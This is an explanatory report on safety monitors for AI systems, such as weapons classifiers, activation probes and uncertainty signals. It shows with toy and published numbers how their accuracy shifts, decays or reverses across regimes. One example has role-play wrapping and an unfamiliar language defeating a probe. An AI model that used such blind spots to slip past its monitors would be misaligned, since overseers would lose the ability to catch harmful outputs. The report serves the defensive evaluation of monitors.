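# Safety monitors whose validity changes or reverses across operating regimes

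## What a safety monitor does and what it means for one to be valid

A safety monitor is a procedure that gives each case a score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The case may be a user's request to an AI system, the system's answer, or an action the system is about to take. An alarm may stop the output, pass the case to a slower and more accurate check, or call in a human reviewer. Developers usually report a monitor's quality as a single number averaged over many conditions. That number can be high even if the monitor works poorly under some of them, such as very long inputs or an unfamiliar subject. Under some conditions, a monitor can even rank safe cases as more dangerous than unsafe ones.

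### Three families of monitor

The most familiar monitors read text. Some are classifiers, which developers train for this one task. Others are judges, which are general-purpose language models instructed to rate what they read. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that Anthropic built to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. While Anthropic's model Claude is still writing its answer, the classifier reads that answer alongside the user's prompt. It reads both because an answer in riddles or code words can look harmless by itself.

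An activation probe is a small classifier that developers train on a language model's activations, the long list of numbers the model computes internally for every token (a word or part of a word) as it processes text. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, use probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in inputs to Google's Gemini. Probes need little extra computation because the model has to compute its activations anyway.

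Uncertainty signals are numbers that operators take as a sign that a model may be wrong. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) studies two of them: the confidence a model states when asked, and the agreement between its answers when it is given the same question several times. A third is the probability of each token, which a model already computes as it writes. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) raise an alarm when the least probable token in a step of a mathematical solution has too low a probability, so that an operator can halt a solution that is going wrong before it is finished.

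### From input to alarm

Suppose a user asks Gemini how to carry out an SQL injection, an attack that inserts database commands into a website's input fields. The model produces a list of activations for each token in the request. The simplest probe that Kramár and colleagues describe reads these lists at one layer in the middle of the model. It multiplies each list by a fixed set of weights, adds up the products to get one number per token, and averages those numbers over the request. Say that this average, plus a constant learned in training, comes to 0.85. A sigmoid function converts this to a score between 0 and 1, in this case 1/(1 + e^−0.85), or about 0.70. If the threshold is 0.5, the request raises an alarm, and the system can run a countermeasure instead of answering normally.

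Kramár and colleagues also test a version with two thresholds. Requests that score below the lower threshold pass, those above the upper one raise an alarm, and a larger language model classifies those in between. In either version, someone has to choose the thresholds beforehand using cases from a particular source, and most of the problems with regimes start with that choice.

### Ten cases and what to compute from them

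The ten requests below are invented. Case E is the SQL injection request. Case D might be a student's question about how a famous data breach happened, which is safe but close enough in wording to an attack to score high.

| Case | Truth | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | unsafe | 0.90 |
| B | unsafe | 0.86 |
| C | unsafe | 0.80 |
| D | safe | 0.74 |
| E | unsafe | 0.70 |
| F | safe | 0.36 |
| G | unsafe | 0.24 |
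| H | safe | 0.20 |
| I | safe | 0.14 |
| J | safe | 0.06 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the monitor raises an alarm on cases A to E. These include four of the five unsafe cases, so *recall*, the share of unsafe cases that trigger an alarm, is 80%. They also include one of the five safe cases, so the *false positive rate* (FPR), the share of safe cases that trigger an alarm, is 20%. A threshold together with its recall and FPR is an *operating point*. Raising the threshold to 0.78 lowers the FPR to zero and recall to 60%. Lowering it to 0.22 raises recall to 100% and the FPR to 40%.

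AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes the ranking without fixing a threshold. The curve plots recall against FPR at every possible threshold. Flach (2016), in *ROC Analysis*, describes the area under it more simply as the probability that a random unsafe case scores higher than a random safe one, with ties counting as half. The toy set has 5 × 5 = 25 pairs of one unsafe and one safe case. Cases A, B and C each outscore all five safe cases, E outscores four and G three. The unsafe case therefore scores higher in 22 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.88. A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1, chance gives 0.5, and 0 means that every safe case outscores every unsafe one.

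*Calibration* is how well a monitor's scores match the actual frequency of unsafe cases. If a score of 0.8 is supposed to mean an 80% chance that a case is unsafe, then about 80% of the cases with that score should be unsafe. The five highest scores in the table average 0.80, and four of those five cases are unsafe. The five lowest average 0.20, and one of those five is unsafe, so the toy monitor is well calibrated in both bands. A monitor that gave all ten cases a score of 0.5 would also be calibrated, because half of them are unsafe, but it couldn't distinguish the unsafe cases from the safe ones. Del and colleagues choose AUROC for their uncertainty signals because a model's stated confidence can rank answers well even when it is poorly calibrated.

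In *selective prediction*, a system answers only when its confidence exceeds a threshold and abstains otherwise. We can treat the ten cases in the toy set as answers to exam questions, where "unsafe" means "wrong" and the score is the estimated chance of being wrong, so confidence is one minus the score. A system that answers every question gets five right. If it answers only when its confidence exceeds 0.5, it gives answers F to J and gets four of the five right. At a threshold of 0.78, it gives only H, I and J, all of them right, and abstains on the other seven.

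In this report, a high score always means danger or error. Schirmer and colleagues use the opposite convention, giving unsafe outputs low scores and raising an alarm when the score falls below the threshold. The sign of their scores must be flipped before comparing monitors, so that a difference in convention isn't mistaken for a reversal.

### Valid for what, and where

An AUROC of 0.88 is not enough to make the toy monitor a valid alarm. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, points out that operators deploy a score, a rule for combining scores and a threshold, and that AUROC does not set a threshold. Gao limits any claim of validity to stated conditions, including what the monitor is supposed to predict, when its score is read, what counts as one case, and which population of cases was used to set the threshold. Extending the claim to other conditions requires an extra assumption,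 which should be checked.

A safety monitor is valid only for a particular target. "Unsafe" can mean that a request has a harmful purpose, or that the model will produce something harmful in reply. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) separate the two in *Measuring the Wrong Thing* because many harmful requests fail. The same scores can therefore rank requests well by purpose and badly by outcome.

A monitor's validity is also specific to a *regime*, a definable set of conditions under which the monitor runs, such as a domain like law or medicine, a range of confidence levels, or a range of task lengths. Kramár and colleagues list error rates separately for short requests, very long requests and multi-turn conversations. To be useful during operation, a regime has to be recognisable before anyone knows the truth about the case, so "requests longer than 10,000 tokens" qualifies but "attacks the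 monitor misses" does not.

### Scale shift, decay and reversal

The same ten requests could arrive in three other regimes, also invented. In the first, the company has replaced the model underneath the probe with a new version, and every score is half as large. In the second, users write in a language absent from the probe's training data, and the scores are scrambled. In the third, users wrap their requests in a role-play, and each score becomes one minus its old value.

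| Case | Truth | New model version | Unfamiliar language | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | unsafe | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| B | unsafe | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.14 |
| C | unsafe | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| D | safe | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| E | unsafe | 0.35 | 0.74 | 0.30 |
| F | safe | 0.18 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| G | unsafe | 0.12 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| H | safe | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.80 |
| I | safe | 0.07 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
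| J | safe | 0.03 | 0.36 | 0.94 |
| **AUROC** | | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.12 |
| **Recall at 0.5** | | 0% | 60% | 20% |
| **FPR at 0.5** | | 0% | 40% | 80% |

The new model version causes a *scale shift*. No score reaches 0.5, so the monitor never raises an alarm. The order of the cases is unchanged, so AUROC, which depends only on order, is still 0.88, and checking it alone would not reveal the problem. Checking calibration would, because the five highest scores now average 0.40 while four of those five cases are still unsafe. Moving the threshold to 0.25 restores the same alarms as before. This works for any change of scale that preserves the order, because each old threshold then has a counterpart on the new scale. A shift can also raise scores and cause many false alarms. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found a probe whose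 FPR rose from 1% to 15% after a model update, though its AUROC hardly changed.

In the unfamiliar language the ranking has *decayed* to chance. Unsafe cases rank above safe ones in 13 of the 25 pairs, which is no different from chance with so few cases. A new threshold can still meet a limit on false alarms: at 0.83 the FPR is back to 20%. But recall is then also 20%, which is what an operator would get on average by flagging two of the ten requests at random. At any threshold, the numbers of unsafe and safe cases flagged differ by at most one.

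Real decay is often partial. A monitor's AUROC might drop from 0.9 to 0.7, for example, and a new threshold then helps a little. *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (Varshney, 2026) found that, on constructed scores, a new threshold recovered 91% of the accuracy lost to a large shift but only 17 to 37% of the accuracy lost to a weakened signal. This is because changing the threshold selects a different trade-off from the same ranking and doesn't improve the ranking itself.

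The role-play regime shows a *reversal*, meaning that safe cases tend to get higher alarm scores than unsafe ones and AUROC is below 0.5. The unsafe case scores higher in only 3 of the 25 pairs. No threshold fixes this monitor either. Lowering the FPR to 20% requires raising the threshold to 0.9, which leaves only one alarm, on the harmless case J. To bring recall back up to 80%, the threshold has to drop to 0.12, where every safe request also raises an alarm.

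So a new threshold fixes only one of the three kinds of change, the scale shift. Different regimes may then need different thresholds, which is practical only if the system can detect which regime it is in.

### Why a reversed monitor is worse than a useless one

Reviewers with time for two of the ten requests will find one unsafe request on average if they choose at random, and two if they take the two highest scores in the original table. In the role-play regime, the two highest scores belong to I and J, both safe, so the reviewers find no unsafe requests and may well conclude that the traffic is clean. A two-threshold system like the one Kramár and colleagues test, with its lower threshold at 0.25, would also pass the unsafe requests A, B and C without a second look. Similarly, a selective prediction system that answers when its confidence exceeds 0.5 would now give answers A to E and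 get one of the five right, whereas it would be right half the time if it answered everything.

How much harm a reversal does depends on which cases it puts in the wrong order. Luo and colleagues describe a filter that uses its false-alarm budget mainly on attacks that would have failed anyway. The filter was still better than none because it could tell harmful requests from harmless ones fairly well, and the reversal affected only how it ranked successful attacks against failed ones. A monitor can therefore do worse than a random choice among the cases it misorders and still be better than no monitor at all.

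A reversed score still carries information, unlike the score of a monitor at chance. Flipping a score changes an AUROC of *a* into 1 − *a*, as Jayabahu (2026) notes in *The Truth Was Never Gone*. In the role-play regime, subtracting each score from 1 brings the AUROC back to 0.88, and the old threshold of 0.5 then works as it did at the start. Jayabahu also cautions that if two properties always occurred together in a probe's training data, the data cannot show which of them the probe detects, and a reversal may be the first sign that it was the wrong one. An operator who flips the score without knowing why it reversed is assuming that the cause will stay the same.

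The flip also needs a reliable way to recognise the regime, since applying it to ordinary requests would ruin a monitor that works. If the regime is unknown, the information is lost, and pooling the ten ordinary requests with their ten role-play versions gives an AUROC of exactly 0.5. Flach warns that a classifier with an AUROC of 0.5 may do very well on some cases and very badly on others. Pooling can also hide or reverse a pattern that holds in every group, which is known as Simpson's paradox.

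## How pooling regimes can hide or create a reversal

An example with two monitors and invented numbers illustrates Simpson's paradox. Suppose a company runs each monitor on 1,000 unsafe cases and counts the alarms. Some cases are short, such as single chat messages, and the rest are long, such as transcripts of an AI agent's work. Monitor A's cases come mostly from the company's agent product, and monitor B's come mostly from its chat product.

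| Unsafe cases caught | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 95 of 100 (95%) | 810 of 900 (90%) |
| Long | 450 of 900 (50%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |
| **All** | 545 of 1,000 (54.5%) | 850 of 1,000 (85%) |

Monitor A has higher recall than monitor B on both short cases (95% versus 90%) and long cases (50% versus 40%), yet its overall recall is only 54.5%, compared with B's 85%. Both monitors do much worse on long cases, as monitors often do on long transcripts, and long cases made up 90% of A's cases but only 10% of B's. On an equal mix of short and long cases, A would catch 72.5% and B 65%.

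A company with only one monitor can run into the same problem. If monitor A's workload shifted from 90% short cases to 90% long cases, its overall recall would fall from 90.5% to 54.5% without any change in the monitor. Even if an update raised recall by five points in both regimes, overall recall would still fall to 59.5%.

### What a pooled AUROC is made of

Unlike recall, AUROC compares unsafe cases with safe ones, so pooling brings in comparisons between cases from different regimes. Let λ be the share of all unsafe–safe pairs in which both cases come from the same regime. Then

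pooled AUROC = λ × within-regime AUROC + (1 − λ) × between-regime AUROC.

The within-regime AUROC is the share of same-regime pairs in which the unsafe case scores higher, and the between-regime AUROC is the same share for pairs from different regimes. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, derives the formula by sorting the pairs into these two groups, so it holds exactly for any set of scores.

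The formula accounts for the earlier pooled AUROC of 0.5 for the ten ordinary requests and their role-play versions. Of the 100 pairs of one safe and one unsafe case, 50 lie within a regime and 50 are mixed. The unsafe case scores higher in 25 of the within-regime pairs (22 ordinary, 3 role-play) and 25 of the mixed pairs, which makes 50 of the 100. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) uses the same decomposition for two groups.

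The two parts can also differ widely. Suppose 900 of 1,000 short cases are safe and 900 of 1,000 long cases are unsafe. One monitor is reversed, with an AUROC of 0.4 in each regime, but scores every long case above every short one. Another works, with an AUROC of 0.9 in each regime, but scores every short case above every long one.

| Unsafe case | Safe case | Pairs | Share won, reversed monitor | Share won, working monitor |
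|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Short | 90,000 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Long | Long | 90,000 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Long | Short | 810,000 | 1 | 0 |
| Short | Long | 10,000 | 0 | 1 |
| **All pairs** | | 1,000,000 | **0.882** | **0.172** |

Of the pairs, 18% come from the same regime. The other 82% mostly pair an unsafe long case with a safe short one, and the reversed monitor ranks all of those correctly because it scores long cases higher. Its pooled AUROC would be 0.81 even if it ranked every safe case above every unsafe one within both regimes.

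Pooling has the opposite effect on the working monitor, which does well in each regime but has a pooled AUROC of 0.172. *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics* (2025) describes how a model can do well inside every cluster and still have a poor global score because it ranks the clusters inconsistently against each other. An operator who saw only the pooled AUROC might decide to flip the monitor's score, which would raise the pooled AUROC to 0.828 but lower the AUROC in each regime from 0.9 to 0.1.

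A score that depends only on the regime is a useful comparison. All pairs within a regime are ties and count as half, so a monitor that reads only the length of a case gets 0.18 × 0.5 + 0.81 = 0.90 in this example. That is slightly better than the reversed monitor's 0.882, so the reversed monitor's score is suspect. *Automated grounding verification of AI statements about chest radiographs* (2026) uses the same arithmetic to find the highest AUROC that a checker could reach when it sees only part of its input.

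The distortion is this large because the regimes differ both in their typical scores and in their share of unsafe cases. If each regime held 500 safe and 500 unsafe cases, half of all safe-unsafe pairs would lie within a regime, and half of the pairs that span regimes would be ranked correctly. The reversed monitor would then have a pooled AUROC of 0.45 and the working monitor 0.70, both on the correct side of 0.5. This distortion is a risk when, for example, a test set's builders take most of the unsafe cases from agent transcripts and most of the safe ones from chat.

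λ also depends on the number of regimes. With *k* regimes of equal size and composition, λ is 1/*k*, so in a pool of ten such domains, only a tenth of the pairs are within-domain pairs.

### When pooling changes the sign

Pooling creates a reversal when a monitor is better than chance within regimes but has a pooled AUROC below 0.5. Subtracting 0.5 from each AUROC in the formula shows that this happens exactly when (1 − λ) × (0.5 − between) is larger than λ × (within − 0.5). For the working monitor, the first product is 0.40 and the second is 0.072, so its pooled AUROC is below 0.5.

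Correlations obey a similar rule. Huang (2026), in *A Unified Theory of Scale*, proves it for geographical data, with zones on a map in the place of regimes. Let *x* be a case's alarm score and *y* a measure of how dangerous the case really is. Part of the variance of each lies between regimes, because regimes have different averages, and the rest lies inside them. If *p* and *q* are the between-regime shares for *x* and *y*, then

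pooled correlation = √(*pq*) × between-regime correlation + √((1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)) × within-regime correlation.

The pooled correlation is the sum of a between-regime term and a within-regime term. Each term is a correlation weighted by how much of the variables' variance lies between or within regimes. The between-regime correlation uses only the regime averages, weighted by regime size, and the within-regime correlation uses each case's distance from its own regime's average. Pooling reverses the sign of the within-regime correlation if and only if the two terms have opposite signs and the between-regime term is larger in absolute value. In Huang's example, the correlation is +0.63 within zones and −1.00 between zone averages, and about 75% of each variable's variance lies between zones. The between-zone term is therefore roughly −0.75 and the within-zone term roughly +0.16, so the pooled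 correlation is about −0.6.

Splitting the data can mislead as well. *The Inverse Simpson Paradox (How To Win Without Overtly Cheating)* (2008) describes a hypothetical litigant who searches for the division of the data that most strongly reverses the overall conclusion, and only then finds a way to describe the groups. Huang shows that, unless two variables have an exact linear relation, someone who can draw three or more zones after seeing the data can make the correlation between zone averages any value from −1 to 1. In one simulation, regrouping the same 400 map units into 20 connected zones changed that correlation from −0.95 to +1.00, while the underlying correlation was +0.35.

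This can happen without anyone cheating. Suppose we divide the same ten ordinary requests into four bands by the monitor's own score, with cutoffs at 0.22, 0.5 and 0.78. The top band contains only unsafe cases and the bottom band only safe ones, so AUROC is undefined in both. Each middle band contains one safe and one unsafe case, and the safe one scores higher. The monitor's AUROC across all ten requests is 0.88, but it looks perfectly reversed in every band where AUROC is defined.

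Two cases per band are too few to prove anything, but larger samples show a milder version of the effect, because a narrow regime leaves out the easy comparisons. *ROC Curves for Spatial Point Patterns and Presence-Absence Data* (2025) reports that distance to the nearest geological fault predicts gold deposits with an AUROC of 0.89 over a whole map, but 0.79 within 20 kilometres of a fault. A fall in AUROC inside a regime therefore doesn't by itself mean that the signal works differently there.

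### Calibration and grouping loss

Pooling can also hide differences in calibration between regimes. Suppose a model answers 1,000 medical and 1,000 legal questions and states 80% confidence every time. It gets 950 of the medical questions and 650 of the legal ones right. Its overall accuracy is 1,600 out of 2,000, or 80%, so it appears well calibrated when all the answers are tested together. But the model is underconfident in medicine and overconfident in law, where it makes seven times as many mistakes.

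*Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) explains how to measure this hidden error, called *grouping loss*. The paper distinguishes three quantities for each case: the model's confidence score *S*, the true probability *Q* that the model is right given everything in the input, and the average *C* of *Q* over all cases with the same confidence score. The expected loss of the confidence scores has three parts. Calibration loss comes from the gap between *S* and *C*, grouping loss from the gap between *C* and *Q*, and irreducible loss from the uncertainty that remains even when *Q* is known.

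The calculation for this example uses squared error and assumes that all questions in a domain are equally hard. *S* and *C* are both 0.80, so the calibration loss is zero. *Q* is 0.95 in medicine and 0.65 in law, each 0.15 away from *C*, so the grouping loss is 0.15² = 0.0225. The irreducible loss is the average of 0.95 × 0.05 and 0.65 × 0.35, or 0.1375. The total loss is 0.16, and a model that stated 95% for medicine and 65% for law would reduce it to 0.1375.

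In practice, nobody knows *Q* for a single question. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that differences in accuracy between groups with the same stated confidence give a lower bound on the grouping loss. If the legal questions are a mix of easy and hard ones, the true loss is higher than 0.0225. But a wide confidence band can make the estimate too high. If an analyst puts all answers with a stated confidence between 50% and 100% into one band, some differences in accuracy reflect differences in confidence, and the estimate needs a correction for them. With such a correction, the researchers find grouping loss in pretrained vision and language models, notably when the test data differ from the training data.

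Grouping loss leads to wrong decisions at some thresholds but not others. A system that answers whenever it has at least an even chance of being right would answer at both 65% and 95%. A system that needs 75% accuracy should abstain on the legal questions, but it would answer them if it relied on the stated 80%.

Pooling can also make useful confidence scores look reversed. Suppose the model now states either 90% or 80% confidence in each answer. Of 1,000 answers at 90% confidence, 900 are legal, with 70% right, and 100 are medical, with 95% right. Of 1,000 answers at 80% confidence, 100 are legal, with 60% right, and 900 are medical, with 90% right. The more confident answers are more accurate in both domains. But when the domains are pooled, 72.5% of the answers at 90% confidence are right, compared with 87% of those at 80%.

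### Predicting the problem instead of the attempt

Several studies have trained probes to predict whether a model will reach the right answer, using only the beginning of its solution. Bulut lists reported AUROCs between 0.79 and 0.95, sometimes from the first four tokens. An operator could use such a probe to stop a failing attempt early and start again. But the probe may only have learned to recognise hard problems, in which case it provides no information about how the current attempt is going.

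To separate the two, Bulut treats each problem as a separate regime. A score that depends only on the problem is the same for all attempts at it, so its within-problem AUROC is exactly 0.5. This check is impossible in the many evaluations that use one attempt per problem, because λ is then zero and the pooled AUROC includes no comparisons between successful and failed attempts at the same problem.

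Bulut built a close copy of one published probe and tested it on public data with repeated attempts at each problem. After four tokens, its pooled AUROC was 0.849 and its within-problem AUROC was 0.496. The within-problem result was indistinguishable from chance at all ten points he measured. On 192,000 solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, a measure of problem difficulty that ignored the reasoning reached an AUROC of 0.873. Another probe, which he designed to detect differences between attempts, detected a small average signal, most of it from three problems with few failures.

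He also tested two small open models under rules he had fixed in advance. A baseline that used only the question, including its difficulty level and topic, predicted success with an AUROC of 0.83. Adding signals from the first 512 tokens of the attempt raised this to 0.85. The 95% confidence interval for the gain ran from −0.054 to +0.167, so the test found no reliable improvement but can't rule out a moderate one.

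A probe that detects problem difficulty is still useful for deciding which problems to send to a stronger model, but it doesn't help an operator decide whether to abandon one attempt and try the same problem again, even if its pooled AUROC is high.

### A study that rejects pooled AUROC as its headline

Ghinassi, Nguyen and Ong (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings*, encountered the same problem with models that accept text, images, audio and video. They used a benchmark of 3,730 questions in four sets: 1,000 audio questions, 1,480 visual questions, and 1,000 multiple-choice and 250 open-ended questions that combine audio and visual material. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and the open model MiniCPM-o 4.5 each answered every question six times. The sets differ greatly in difficulty, with accuracy ranging from around 40% on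 the open-ended set to over 80% on the visual one.

Most pairs of a right and a wrong answer in the pool therefore come from different sets. Any signal that happens to give higher confidence on easy sets will order these pairs correctly, even if it can't tell right from wrong inside any set. For this reason, Ghinassi and colleagues put the pooled AUROCs in an appendix and use the unweighted average of the four sets as their main result. The choice changes which signal comes out ahead:

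| Signal | Model | Pooled AUROC | Average of four sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of the sampled answers (Semantic Volume) | Gemini | 0.637 | 0.602 |
| Match between reasoning and media (average grounding) | Gemini | 0.612 | 0.610 |
| Model's own estimate when asked (Self-Probing) | MiniCPM | 0.698 | 0.656 |
| Combined score from the reasoning | MiniCPM | 0.650 | 0.660 |

The leads in the last column are tiny, so they are weak evidence that the grounding score or the combined score is better. But they do show that much of the other two signals' pooled lead came from comparisons between sets. The researchers keep some pooled comparisons because, they argue, two methods tested on the same questions share the between-set part, so it largely cancels. Their own table is a reason to be cautious about this argument, since the between-set part evidently didn't cancel for these pairs of signals.

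An average can also hide a reversal. *Self-consistency*, the share of the six answers that agree with the most common one, had an AUROC of 0.563 on Gemini's multiple-choice answers, 0.633 on the open-ended ones and 0.723 on the visual ones. On audio it was 0.451, so greater agreement went with more errors. A calibration curve fitted on 200 separate audio questions also sloped the wrong way. The average over the four sets is 0.593 and the pooled value is 0.599. Both are above 0.5, so neither shows the reversal on audio. With MiniCPM, self-consistency had an AUROC of 0.724 on the same audio questions.

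Pooling also appears to create a reversal in the paper. With MiniCPM, another grounding score has an AUROC above 0.5 in all four sets (0.544 to 0.722), but one table lists its pooled AUROC as 0.463. However, a different table gives 0.637 for the same score and model, so 0.463 may be an error.

### Response length as a confounder

Length can distort an evaluation's labels as well as its scores. Researchers who test uncertainty signals on thousands of answers often use a program to label which answers are right. A common choice is ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that an answer shares with a reference answer. Its F1 version penalises extra words.

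Suppose the reference answer is "Marie Curie". A model that replies with only those words gets an F1 score of 1. A model that replies "The first woman to win a Nobel Prize was the physicist Marie Curie" gets 0.27, because only 2 of its 13 words match. With a threshold of 0.3, which is common in this field, the program marks the longer answer as wrong. Now suppose the uncertainty signal is the probability of the whole answer, which is the product of its token probabilities. If each word is one token with a probability of 0.9, the short answer has a probability of 0.81 and the long one 0.25. The signal flags the long answer as uncertain and the program marks it as wrong, so the evaluation counts a success for the signal even though both answers are correct.

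Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, prove that such shared bias differs from ordinary labelling mistakes. Let *a* be the share of answers marked right that really are right, and *b* the share of answers marked wrong that really are wrong. If the mistakes have nothing to do with the uncertainty signal, their formula simplifies to

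measured AUROC = 0.5 + (*a* + *b* − 1) × (true AUROC − 0.5).

With *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.8, a true AUROC of 0.80 becomes 0.71. Every signal's AUROC moves towards 0.5 by the same proportion, so with enough data the best signal still ranks first. But if the mistakes depend on something that also affects the signal, the measured AUROC can be too high or too low, by a different amount for each signal. The ranking may then be wrong however many answers the researchers collect.

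Santilli and colleagues tested 8 uncertainty methods with 7 ways of marking answers, on 4 question-answering datasets and 4 models with around 7 billion parameters. The ranking of the methods depended on how the answers were marked. When the researchers used word overlap or similarity of text representations, answer length alone was competitive with the actual uncertainty methods. When they used language models as judges, length ranked last. Four people checked each of 450 answers, and the language-model judges agreed with them more than the other marking methods did. The researchers warn that a judge can also share a bias with the uncertainty method, for example if the same model produces both the marks and the uncertainty score.

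*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tests detectors of hallucinations, which are fluent but false answers, against labels from ROUGE-L and from a language-model judge. The experiments use Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on three datasets of 3,610 to 4,150 questions each. The largest gap is for *perplexity*, a signal based on the average probability of the tokens, with Mistral on questions from Google searches. Its AUROC was 0.852 with ROUGE-L labels and 0.584 with the judge's. The paper reports this as a 45.9% drop, dividing the difference by the lower figure, but as a share of the original 0.852 the drop is 31%.

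In another experiment, the researchers repeated sentences in Mistral's answers without adding information. After four repetitions, the measured AUROC on the same questions rose from 0.852 to 0.964.

Length remained a strong signal even with the judge's labels. The table gives the average AUROC over the three datasets when the models had seen five example answers.

| Signal | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
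| Length of one answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Average length of several answers | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Variation in length | 0.751 | 0.610 |
| Perplexity | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| Eigenscore (consistency of internal representations) | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| Semantic entropy (variety of meanings among sampled answers) | 0.773 | 0.732 |

On both models, at least one length measure beats Eigenscore, but the best detector beats every length measure. This conflicts with the results of Santilli and colleagues, who found that length ranked last when a judge graded the answers, possibly because they asked their models for a single brief sentence, which may have left less variation in length. In *The Illusion of Progress*, wrong answers tended to be longer, so length was a real sign of error as well as a source of bad labels.

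*The Illusion of Progress* also reports that Eigenscore correlates with length at 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral, and concludes that sophisticated detectors may mostly measure length. The correlations alone can't establish this, because two signals that both predict errors will tend to correlate with each other. Perplexity's correlation with length even changes sign between models, from +0.84 for Llama to −0.42 for Mistral.

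A more direct test is to compare answers of similar length. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) evaluated 46 uncertainty estimators on four datasets with three models in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* They ran this test on RAGTruth, a dataset in which people marked every passage that the supplied documents didn't support. For Llama 2 13B, the share of answers with such a passage rose from 27% in the shortest fifth to 85% in the longest. Token count was the best signal for this model, with an AUROC of 0.75. Within the fifths, its average AUROC was only 0.54 to 0.57, which is partly inevitable because answers in the same fifth have similar lengths.

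The other estimators did not follow a common pattern. For Mistral 7B, the probability of the whole answer and a related measure for individual claims stayed informative in all five groups, with AUROCs from 0.64 to 0.75. For the two Llama models, both measures were near or below chance within the groups. Agnimo and colleagues found no recurring dependence on length across the estimators, and conclude that length doesn't explain every estimator's performance.

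Their result doesn't weaken the case against ROUGE-L labels, because human annotators labeled RAGTruth. It does count against the idea that uncertainty signals in general only measure length, although the test covers one dataset and three fairly old models. Length still mattered for some combinations of estimator and model. For Llama 2 13B, AttentionScore, which uses the model's attention weights, had an overall AUROC of 0.69, but its AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.77 across the five length groups.

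## Confidence signals that fail or reverse for some groups and domains

In selective prediction, a model treats low confidence as a warning sign and declines to answer when its confidence is below a threshold. Raising the threshold usually makes the remaining answers more accurate on average. But *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) showed that accuracy on those answers can fall for some groups even while the average improves.

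### When abstaining lowers accuracy

Jones and colleagues give each answer a *margin*, which is the model's confidence if the answer is right and minus the confidence if it is wrong. A confident mistake has a large negative margin, and a hesitant answer has a margin near zero whether it is right or not. At a threshold *t*, the system gives the right answers with margins of *t* or more and the wrong answers with margins of −*t* or less. It abstains on everything in between. If *F*(*m*) is the share of cases with a margin of at most *m*, then

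accuracy at threshold *t* = (1 − *F*(*t*)) / (*F*(−*t*) + 1 − *F*(*t*)).

The numerator is the share of all cases that the system answers correctly, and the denominator is the share it answers at all.

Raising the confidence threshold improves accuracy only if it removes a larger proportion of the wrong answers than of the right ones. Jones and colleagues prove that, for a broad family of margin distributions, accuracy rises with the threshold if it is at least 50% without abstention, and falls if it is below 50%. The distribution has to be symmetric and *left-log-concave*, meaning that the logarithm of its cumulative distribution function *F* is concave up to the mean. Normal distributions meet both conditions, but distributions with very heavy tails, such as the Cauchy distribution, are not left-log-concave. Their most extreme margins are negative almost as often as positive, so accuracy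 drifts back towards 50% at high thresholds.

Suppose a model answers yes/no questions from two groups of users, and the margins in each group follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The mean margin is 1 in the large group and −0.25 in the small group, which supplies a tenth of the questions.

| | Large group | Small group | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without abstention | 84% | 40% | 80% |
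| Accuracy at a threshold of 1 | 96% | 32% | 91% |
| Share answered at a threshold of 1 | 52% | 33% | 50% |
| AUROC of low confidence for errors | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.74 |

With abstention, the small group gets worse answers than it did without any monitor, and its share of all mistakes rises from 30% to 53%. An operator who saw only the last column would still conclude that abstention works well.

The reason is easiest to see at a single confidence level. For a choice between two options, Jones and colleagues define confidence as half the logarithm of the odds that the model gives its answer, so a confidence of 1 corresponds to a probability of 88%. The share of these answers that are right depends on the ratio of the normal curve's height at +1 to its height at −1. In the large group, the ratio is e² to 1, so 88% are right and the model is perfectly calibrated. In the small group, the ratio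 is e^−0.5 to 1, so only 38% are right. At a confidence of 2, which corresponds to a probability of 98%, only 27% of the small group's answers are right.

### Five datasets and one clear reversal

Jones and colleagues looked for this effect in five datasets where earlier work had found that models rely on a *spurious correlation*, a feature that usually accompanies the correct label but doesn't determine it. They divided each dataset into groups by label and feature, then tracked the group with the lowest starting accuracy as the model abstained more often.

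| Dataset | Task | Misleading feature | Accuracy of the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Hair colour in photos of celebrities | Gender | Falls |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Water or land in the background | Rises, then falls |
| CheXpert-device | Fluid around the lung in X-rays | Support device, such as a chest drain | Rises, then falls |
| CivilComments | Toxic or harmless comment | Mention of Christianity | Mixed |
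| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | Negation words | Rises slowly |

Average accuracy rose on all five datasets. On CelebA, the worst group was blond men, who appeared in 1,387 of the 162,770 training photos. The model initially got fewer than half of the photos in this group right, and it was wrong more often when it was more confident, as the theorem predicts. On MultiNLI there was no reversal, but the gap between groups still grew. When the model answered only half of the questions, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the second-worst.

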